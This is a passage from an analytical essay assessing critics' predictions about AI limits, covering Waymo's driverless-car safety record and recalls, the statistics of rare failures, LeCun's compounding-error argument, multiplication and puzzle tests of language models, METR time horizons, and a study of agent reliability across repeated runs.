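Brooks published his own predictions on January 1, 2018, and promised to review them every year until 2050. In most of them, he predicted that something would not happen before a given year. The table lists the main ones about driverless cars.

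| Prediction | Not before | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A freeway lane only for driverless cars | 2021 | Right; there is still no such lane |
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 or 2022 | Depends on whether remote help is allowed |
| Driverless taxis in 10 major US cities | 2025 | Right |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Open, probably right |
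| Driverless taxis in a major US city that stop anywhere a passenger asks | 2032 | Too pessimistic, unless remote help disqualifies them |
| Driverless taxis on every street of Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Open |

The 2032 prediction is his clearest miss. In a January 2025 comment, Brooks conceded that the San Francisco service of Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he noted that people still helped the cars remotely and that the cars were less flexible than human drivers about where they stopped. He repeated the comment in the 2026 scorecard.

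The prediction about the first taxi service is harder to score, partly because the result depends on the meaning of "self-driving", which has shifted since 2018. Brooks's 2021 scorecard gives 2022 as the earliest year and his 2026 scorecard gives 2021, although he says he has not changed the predictions. In October 2020, Waymo opened a service to the public in a suburb of Phoenix, with nobody in the driver's seat. Brooks did not count it because remote staff still oversaw the cars. Anyone who allows remote help and accepts a suburb as part of a major city would call him slightly too pessimistic here too.

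Forecasts that something won't happen before a given date are also easy to get right. Someone who said that nothing would happen before 2100 would have a perfect record for decades. The best evidence of Brooks's judgment is therefore a date that turned out to be close, as his date for ten cities did. Waymo operated in five cities at the end of 2025. By November 2026 it served 13 areas according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), or 15 according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Brooks was much closer than the executives, and his largest error so far was expecting too little.

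### How Waymo compares with human drivers

By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, as Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June.

Waymo estimates that over this distance its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes that injured anyone than human drivers would have had. That is about 180 crashes instead of about 1,020, or 0.67 per million miles instead of 3.77. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the estimated reduction was 95 percent, or about three instead of 58.

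Waymo made the comparison as follows:

1. It counted every crash in its federally required reports in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the car, regardless of fault.
2. It estimated the human rate from police reports and traffic figures for passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaving out freeways.
3. It raised the human rate to allow for the roughly 32 percent of injury crashes that never reach the police.
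4. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most, because crash rates vary from one neighborhood to another.

The correction in step 3 favors Waymo, but not by enough to change the result. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74 percent. Waymo made no such correction for crashes that set off an airbag, and those were also down by 82 percent.

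The airbag figure also helps answer the objection in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that driverless cars often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and the reduction in crashes that set them off was just as large.

The human rate also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A careful, sober driver presumably does better than average, but Waymo says nobody has the mileage figures to calculate how much better. The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and it covers cities with hardly any snow.

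An independent study reached a similar conclusion with less data. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group, examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers read the descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That was 68 percent fewer per mile than human drivers had, and Waymo had 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

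Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35 percent lower in San Francisco, and 4 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. IIHS had to rely on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily. Other companies did not publish their mileage, so nobody could calculate the same rate for them.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. Reimer also thinks that matching human drivers' safety is too low a standard for a large expansion, and that the cars would have to be "magnitudes safer". His second point is about what the public should accept, not whether the crash figures are right.

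### Closed lanes, flooded roads and police signals

The same cars kept making mistakes that few human drivers would make. In December 2025 Waymo recalled 3,067 driving systems because they might pass a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing, according to itsrecalled's *Waymo 5th Generation Ads recalled over injury risk* (2025), a copy of the federal notice. Such recalls are usually software updates, and the cars stay with the company. Another recall followed in May 2026 because a car on a faster road might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator.

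Construction zones caused the most trouble. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cases in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for a closed ramp and into planned freeway work. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began resuming freeway operations on June 25.

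On November 5, three cars drove into another active closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation on November 11, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market. It said the incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

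Later that month Waymo issued two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The recalls concerned closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo was still working on a remedy for the closed-lane problem, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

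Every affected car had received the earlier construction update by June 29, so the November incidents happened despite it. Similarly, training KataGo against known attacks did not stop new versions of the same trick from working. The update may have prevented many other mistakes of this kind, but Waymo has not published how often its cars handled closures correctly.

### Why rare failures are hard to rule out

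Serious failures can be too rare to measure even after a very long test. Let *r* be the chance of a fatal crash in any one mile. The chance of driving *N* miles without one is

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

This chance drops to 5 percent when *rN* is about 3. A higher rate would make a clean record less likely still, so *N* miles with no deaths allow one to say, with 95 percent confidence, that

r < 3 / N

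The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The table applies the same calculation to more common events.

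| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a single event |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Death, at a tenth of the human rate | 0.109 | 2.75 billion |

This is why Waymo can make a strong case about injuries but not about deaths. It has driven 271.3 million miles, close to the 275 million in the table, but 275 million is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to nearly 580 million. Waymo says it has not driven enough to compare deaths. The national death rate is also a poor standard for its cars, because that rate includes freeways and motorcycles.

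Measuring the death rate precisely would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock found that an estimate accurate to within 20 percent requires observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at human drivers' death rate. A fleet that drove five million miles a week would need about 34 years to cover that distance.

The rule also depends on every mile being an independent test of the same car. Waymo changes its software regularly, so miles driven on older versions are only partial evidence about the current one. Because all the cars run similar software, they can make the same mistake together, as seven did on May 18. A fleet could drive a very long way without a death and then have several in one unfamiliar situation.

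### What each further cut in errors costs

Rare failures may also be expensive to remove. Researchers often find that a network's error falls as a power of the computing used to train it. If *C* is the amount of computing and *a* is a positive number that measures how quickly the error falls, then

error is proportional to C^(−a)

Cutting the error to a tenth then takes 10^(1/a) times as much computing. With *a* = 0.5 the factor is 100, with *a* = 0.25 it is 10,000, and with *a* = 0.1 it is 10 billion.

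Suppose a car wrongly enters a closed lane once every million miles, the goal is once every 100 million, and *a* is 0.25. Reaching the goal takes two tenfold cuts in the error rate, and each cut multiplies the computing by 10,000, so the total increases by a factor of 100 million. If the original training cost $1 million, the new training would cost $100 trillion. This value of *a* is only an illustration, and the error that researchers measure in training may not fall at the same rate as crashes.

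The formula suggests one reason why scaling might overcome objections about performance ceilings sooner than objections about rare situations. Cutting errors from 10 percent to 1 percent raises a benchmark score from 90 to 99, and the benchmark looks nearly solved. Another tenfold cut requires multiplying resources by the same factor again but raises the score by less than one point. A driverless car may need several more tenfold cuts after that.

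Engineers can avoid scaling if they find a method that takes fewer resources. They can collect examples of construction zones, write a special rule for school buses, or keep the cars off freeways. Each method addresses a kind of failure that somebody has already noticed.

### Three claims about driverless cars

Critics correctly predicted that driverless cars would not be common by 2020. A person could make that prediction about timing without believing that the technology had any permanent limit.

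A stronger claim is that driverless cars would never be safer than people. Brooks gave dates and did not call the goal impossible, but Marcus came closer to this claim with his remark about Manhattan traffic. On the evidence so far, the claim is wrong for injuries on the city streets where Waymo operates. The evidence does not yet settle the question for deaths, freeways or snow. Since the claim is an objection about rare situations, its failure on city streets counts against the hypothesis that such objections last.

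Critics also said that odd failures would continue, and so far they have. The injury rate can still be low, because people cause most of their crashes in familiar ways, such as speeding or looking at a phone. A car that never does either can make some strange mistakes and still have fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars, for example, had 15 injury crashes at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. But a regulator may reasonably worry about a car that drives at speed into a road crew's lane, even if nobody has been hurt yet.

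### Maps, sensors and remote staff

Waymo's success comes partly from limiting where its cars operate, not only from larger networks and more data. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. A map shows the car where the lanes and traffic lights should be, so it has less to work out while driving. Before it had a permanent fix for the flooding problem, Waymo updated its maps and tightened its weather limits, according to NHTSA. These measures kept the cars away from some dangerous situations but did not teach them anything about floods.

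How much extra sensors help is harder to judge. Waymo's cars use laser scanners and radar as well as cameras, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Brooks reported that Tesla's much smaller service in Austin had at least seven accidents by October 2025, with an employee in the front seat of every car. But the two companies also differ in their maps, software and years of testing, so any difference in their safety records can't be attributed to the sensors alone.

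Remote staff do part of the task that critics thought was too hard for driverless cars. When a Waymo car encounters a confusing situation, it can request more information from a person. Waymo says this help is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely. After the construction incidents, the company made more remote help available to cars that enter a closed zone.

On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm. A single car rarely meets a dark light, but the fleet crossed more than 7,000 that day and sent so many requests at once that some cars blocked intersections while they waited.

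Brooks wrote in January 2026 that the companies did not publicize how often their cars needed human help, and that people believed it was every few miles. He considers this rate the most important number for the business, because every request costs money. The rate would also help show how much the cars have learned. If requests per mile fell steadily while the crash rate stayed low and the service spread to new roads, the software would be handling more of the unusual situations itself.

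## Errors that multiply over many steps

Unlike a Waymo car, a language model writing a long answer on its own usually can't stop and get help from a person when it runs into difficulty. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from the text so far, including the tokens it has already written. LeCun has argued that this makes long answers almost certain to go wrong.

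### LeCun's formula

Let *e* be the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and suppose that nothing later can bring it back. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct at the end is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the whole answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about 37 percent of the time, and an answer of 5,000 tokens less than 1 percent of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) traces this argument about compounding errors to a paper LeCun published in 2022. On a slide for a debate in March 2023, LeCun concluded that autoregressive language models "are doomed" and that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign.

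The formula alone does not support that conclusion. The longest answer that succeeds with chance *s* has

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e) ≈ −ln(s) / e

tokens, so halving *e* doubles the workable length.

| Chance of a fatal error per token (e) | Tokens at 50% success | Tokens at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 10 |
| 0.0005 | 1,386 | 20 |
| 0.0001 | 6,931 | 100 |

A model can reliably give correct answers of any given length if *e* is small enough. The formula therefore implies "doomed" only if *e* cannot fall far enough for useful work, which is a ceiling objection. The prediction that success will keep dropping as answers get longer is a tail objection, and it could be right even if "doomed" is wrong.

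### Clustered errors, recovery and harmless words

The formula assumes that errors are independent, which LeCun acknowledged was "a very strong assumption" in a later interview quoted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. Suppose that half of all questions are easy for a model and produce no fatal errors, while the other half have *e* = 0.002. The average is still 0.001, but the model gets 57 percent of its 1,000-token answers right, compared with the 37 percent the formula predicts. At 5,000 tokens, it gets 50 percent right, while the formula predicts less than 1 percent.

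The formula also assumes that mistakes are permanent. Models that reason in writing often put down a wrong intermediate result, notice it and correct it. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and a chance of returning from the second to the first. If *r* is the chance of recovering at each step, the chance of being on track after *n* steps is

r / (e + r) + (e / (e + r)) × (1 − e − r)^n

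With *r* = 0 this is LeCun's formula again. With *e* = 0.001 and *r* = 0.01, it levels off at about 91 percent, however long the answer gets. Miranda suggests testing which model fits real systems better but reports no results. Recovery also helps only if the mistake can be undone, as an arithmetic error can. An agent that deletes the wrong database may have no way to restore it.

Finally, some tokens matter more than others. Most of the words in an explanation could change without making it wrong. If only 50 of the 1,000 tokens can make the answer wrong, and each does so with probability 0.001, the answer is correct 95 percent of the time. LeCun could reply that *e* is an average that already accounts for this, but then nobody can estimate *e* by counting odd word choices, and it might not stay the same as answers get longer.

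LeCun thought developers could reduce errors by training a model on the questions people usually ask, perhaps 80 percent of them, but that an enormous number of other prompts would remain. This moves the argument from long answers to unusual questions. According to The Decoder, he argued in a later debate with the Google DeepMind researcher Adam Brown that the physical world is too rich and continuous for a system that predicts tokens.

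### Multiplication and word problems

Long multiplication is a good test for compounding errors because one wrong digit ruins the answer and the number of steps is easy to control. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to multiply pairs of whole numbers without a calculator. It got 59 percent of products right when both numbers had three digits, 4 percent when both had four and none when both had five. The researchers argued that the model was matching pieces of calculations it had seen in training, and showed mathematically that if each step has some chance of error, failure on long problems becomes nearly certain.

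The drop was steeper than LeCun's formula predicts. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16. If each product had the same risk of error, accuracy would have fallen from 59 percent to about 39 percent, not to 4 percent. The number of carries and additions also grows, but something besides the number of steps probably lowered accuracy too, such as the rarity of numbers that long in the training data.

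In September 2024 the computer scientist Yuntian Deng tested multiplication on OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before it answers. He found decent accuracy up to nine digits by nine, whereas GPT-4o struggled beyond four by four. Earlier that year, Deng, Choi (who had also worked on *Faith and Fate*) and Shieber had trained GPT-2 Small, a tiny model from 2019, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99 percent accuracy. As described in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024), they first trained it to write out the working and then gradually removed the written steps. As with SCAN, special training removed a failure that had looked like a limit of the network.

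*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), a study from Apple, ran a similar test on school word problems. It turned 100 questions from a popular benchmark into templates, changed the names and numbers to make 50 versions of each, and then added clauses that required more steps. The score of Google's small Gemma 2 9B model fell from about 79 percent on the basic version to about 42 percent with two added clauses. OpenAI's o1-preview showed no such drop, scoring about 93 percent on the basic version and about 94 percent with two added clauses.

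The study is better known for a different change, adding irrelevant remarks to its questions. One question asked how many kiwis a man had picked over three days and mentioned that five of them were smaller than average. Several models subtracted the five. Such remarks cut accuracy by up to 65 percent, and o1-preview's accuracy fell to about 77 percent. This is a weakness, but accumulated errors cannot explain it, because the remarks add no steps to the calculation.

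### Apple's puzzles

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles whose size the researchers could increase one step at a time. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *d* disks takes 2^d − 1 moves. The researchers asked models trained to reason, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to write out every move.

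The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero on larger ones. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure did not help much. Many readers took the failure as proof that the models were not really reasoning.

LeCun's formula predicts this kind of collapse without that assumption. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the chance of success. A model that makes one fatal mistake per 1,000 moves would solve seven disks 88 percent of the time, ten disks 36 percent of the time and 12 disks less than 2 percent of the time. A constant, fairly low error rate therefore appears as a steep drop when success is plotted against the number of disks.

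Alex Lawsen raised two problems with the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that listed the model Claude Opus as an author. The full list of moves for a large tower might not fit within the models' output limit, and some models had stopped early and written that the list was getting too long. Another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three, but the study had marked models wrong for not solving it. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the tower moves instead, several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks.

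The complaint about the river puzzle was right, but the complaint about output limits explains less, because models were already failing at sizes whose solutions would have fit easily within those limits. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated both tests. Models handled solvable versions of the river puzzle with more than 100 pairs, but they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes 255 moves.

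In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* describes how they split the task into single moves, asked the small model GPT-4.1-mini for each move several times, and accepted a move once it led by enough votes. A simpler voting scheme shows why this works. If each answer has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, a majority of five independent answers has about a one in 100 million chance of being wrong, and the votes for all the moves come out right about 99 percent of the time. With only three answers per move, they would all come out right about 4 percent of the time.

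Voting works only if the errors are mostly independent, the same assumption that makes the decay in LeCun's formula so steep. The researchers also supplied the strategy, so the model only had to carry it out. Still, accuracy did not decay over a million steps, even though they changed neither the model nor how it predicts tokens.

These tasks reveal little about a 2026 model that can use tools. Multiplication takes one line of code, and a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is as short for 20 disks as for three. The model writes a few dozen tokens and the computer does the remaining steps. A critic can fairly object that the network has avoided the long task, though people also use calculators. That objection is weaker for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, because AI agents wrote its 13.4 million lines. For the agents to have an even chance of writing them all without a fatal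 error, the chance of such an error would have to be about one in 19 million per line. More likely, they made many mistakes, which the proof checker caught.

### Small gains per step

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues tried to measure execution by itself. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then showed them a few words per turn and asked for a running total. The models didn't need to plan or know anything beyond the dictionary; they only had to look up numbers and add them repeatedly.

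Even models that made no mistakes on the first turn lost accuracy as the turns went on, and larger models lasted longer. A single-step benchmark would not have shown this difference. By the formula above, raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent adds less than one point to a benchmark score but lengthens the task a model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. The same arithmetic made the last few errors of a driverless car so expensive to remove. Here it helps developers, because a small improvement that looks like stagnation can make much longer tasks possible.

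Sinha and colleagues also found that the errors were not independent. When they filled the earlier turns with wrong totals, models made more mistakes on later turns, and making the models larger did not fix this. These models therefore become more likely to err after a mistake, which is worse than LeCun assumed. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432 steps in a single turn, and GPT-5 completed more than 1,000.

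Adding up numbers is much simpler than most work. For evidence about realistic tasks, researchers usually turn to time horizons.

### METR's time horizons

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. It describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, mostly in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR takes a type of average of their successful times, and uses estimates for some tasks that lack reliable times.
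2. An AI agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time *t*:

success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

4. It reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which is *h*, or 80 percent, which is *h* × 4^(−1/β).

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent often finishes them much faster. The number β measures how steeply success drops as tasks get longer.

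The first study of this kind found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table gives both horizons for three models from 2025. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), and the figures for the OpenAI models come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong.

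| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated to succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person about 12 hours. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, whose author works at METR, the 95 percent confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model had solved most of the test. Of the 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least once and four reliably.

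Since then, models have exceeded the range the test can measure. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart but warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, and noticed that it sometimes misread subtle instructions.

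In November, METR published the results of a new round of tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially in tests that included much longer tasks, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

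The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. A doubling also doesn't always mean the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

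### A half-life for AI agents

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggested in 2025 that METR's results follow from something very like LeCun's formula. He replaced the chance of a fatal error per token with a chance per minute of human working time, and assumed that it stays the same throughout a task. An agent then has a half-life, as a radioactive atom does. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks:

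success = 0.5^(t / h)

Setting the left side to *p* gives the horizon for any success rate:

horizon at p = h × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 of the 50 percent horizon, the 99 percent horizon is about 1/69 of it, and the 99.9 percent horizon is about 1/693. An agent that succeeds half the time on 12-hour tasks could thus succeed 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about ten minutes. If horizons double every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about three and a half years after the 50 percent horizon did.

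Ord considered the measured ratio of 0.25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet close enough to 0.32, given the noise. The later ratios of 0.22 and 0.18 are further away. At a ratio of 0.32, GPT-5 would have had an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, but the measured horizon was 25 minutes. But such ratios depend on how researchers process the data. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports a fitted slope for GPT-5 that implies a ratio of about 0.29.

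The constant failure rate model did not fit people either. In METR's data, they succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and more than 20 percent of 12-hour tasks, where the model would predict less than 1 percent. Ord thought that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but pointed out that mixing strong and weak workers in one group could produce the same curve.

In February 2026 Ord withdrew the assumption of a constant rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task according to a number *k*:

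success = 0.5^((t / h)^k)

When *k* is 1, the failure rate stays constant, and when *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Estimates of *k* for AI models clustered around 0.6 and changed little between older and newer models, while the estimate for people was 0.37. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task.

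That sounds like good news for AI, but it lowers the estimate for very reliable work. If the 50 percent horizon stays fixed, a curve that falls more slowly on long tasks has to fall faster on short ones. Here is what three curves imply for an agent with a 12-hour horizon:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes |
| METR's type of curve, with β = 0.8 | 2.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |
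| Weibull, with k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds |

The reanalysis that changed Ord's mind found that METR's curve and the Weibull curve fitted the data about equally well, so Ord called 99 percent horizons "deeply uncertain". METR (2026) estimated in January that measuring these horizons directly would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, with far fewer than one in 100 of them faulty. If 2 percent of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98 percent, and its 99 percent horizon would come out as zero.

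### Whether errors really compound

Zhao argues that these curves cannot show what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the failure rate within each task is constant. The agent would complete 58 percent of one-hour tasks and 45 percent of two-hour tasks. Someone who treated the two-hour tasks as longer versions of the one-hour tasks would wrongly conclude that the agent becomes more reliable as it works, getting through the first hour 58 percent of the time and, when it does, the second 77 percent of the time. The second figure is higher only because the agent has already failed most of the hard tasks in the first hour.

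Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that, in a standard model of such mixtures, a fitted value of 0.6 is compatible with any true *k* of 0.6 or more, including values above 1, where the failure rate rises as the task goes on. Repeated runs of the same task provide some evidence about the true value. In METR's data, they gave no evidence that the rate falls, and for five leading models in the older of two data sets they indicated that it rises. Compounding errors would produce a rising rate, but so would tasks whose difficulty for AI grows faster than the time people need. Distinguishing the two would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

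METR found direct evidence that tasks differ a great deal. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If random errors at a steady rate were the main cause of failure, it would have had mixed results on nearly all of them. Longer tasks are more likely to include something the agent cannot do, and much of the decline in success with length must come from failures of this kind, which LeCun's formula doesn't describe.

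### Messier work

METR's tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program, so results on them may overstate the models' abilities. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons based on METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. At 80 percent success, the METR-based estimate for the best models on September 1 was 26.7 hours. The internal figures were about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google, which makes the estimate 133 and 177 times as long. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41.

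The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from a general index of AI ability, not a METR measurement, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. But these problems would have to be enormous to account for so wide a gap. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* considers the 80 percent figure mainly useful for deciding what work to hand over without checking it. Anyone who wants to do that should probably plan on tasks that take minutes rather than hours, unless the work resembles METR's tasks.

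Very long projects might be easier than the curves suggest. Planned Obsolescence points out that several people can't usefully split the debugging of one small fault, but a month of software work splits fairly well into pieces, and a project of several years nearly always does. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, a group of them, some acting as managers, might be able to keep a project of any size going. The author doubts this will fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly may itself take two months. Dividing the work would still stop the risk of failure from growing with a project's length, much as voting on single moves did for the Tower of Hanoi.

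### Was "doomed" right?

The length of task that models fail about half the time grew from one hour to roughly 12 in the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, though the second figure could be off by a factor of two or more. Both models predict one token after another, the method that LeCun's slide called "doomed". If this meant that such systems could not produce long, correct work, it was wrong. LeCun might answer that reasoning, tools and checkers amount to the redesign he asked for, but the models still use the sequential prediction that his slide criticized.

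Success rates still fall as tasks get longer. Every model in the table has a much shorter time horizon at 80 percent success than at 50 percent, and no one has shown that the newest models are different. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so this decline does not prove a flaw specific to neural networks. But estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 99 percent of the time range from less than one minute to ten minutes. If the 50 percent horizon keeps doubling every seven months and the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape, agents will reach a 99 percent horizon of 12 hours between three and a half and six years after they reach a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. LeCun's warning will remain good advice for some time for users who need 99 percent reliability and cannot check the work.

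This roughly fits the hypothesis: models have passed the predicted ceilings, but the objection about tail failures still holds. Scaling explains only part of the progress. Larger models lasted longer in Sinha and colleagues' test, but reasoning before answering fixed a problem that greater size had not. The million correct moves came from a small model, with voting used to override its mistakes.

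## Agents that succeed once but not every time

METR's time horizons combine results from many different tasks, so they are little help in judging whether an agent that finishes a task once would finish it again. Testing that requires giving the agent the same task repeatedly. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 (Claude 3 Haiku) and May 2026 (Gemini 3.5 Flash). Their study is the most direct test of the hypothesis because they measured accuracy and reliability in the same models.

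### Five runs of every task

The models worked as agents on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, each with one short correct answer. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent handles simulated customers' bookings and refunds. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

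Each agent attempted each task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the researchers turned off random word choice in the models. Results still varied because factors such as server load cause tiny rounding differences in the computation.

The researchers then used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. They used other software to make some of the agents' tools fail, or to change the names and date formats in the data. After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. The researchers also used GPT-4o to check the records of the agents' work for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

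Rabanser and colleagues grouped their twelve measures into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

- *Consistency* is whether the agent gets the same result each time, by similar steps and at similar cost.
- *Robustness* is how much of its accuracy remains after rewording, tool failures or changes of format.
- *Predictability* is whether its confidence matches its results.
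- *Safety* is how often it breaks rules and how much harm that could do.

The overall reliability score is the average of the first three. Safety has its own score because an average could hide rare but severe failures.

Predictability requires both calibration and discrimination. An agent is well calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. If it reports 70 percent confidence on each of 100 tasks and gets 70 of them right, its calibration is perfect, but a user cannot tell which 30 answers are wrong. To help the user spot them, the agent also needs discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

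### The consistency formula

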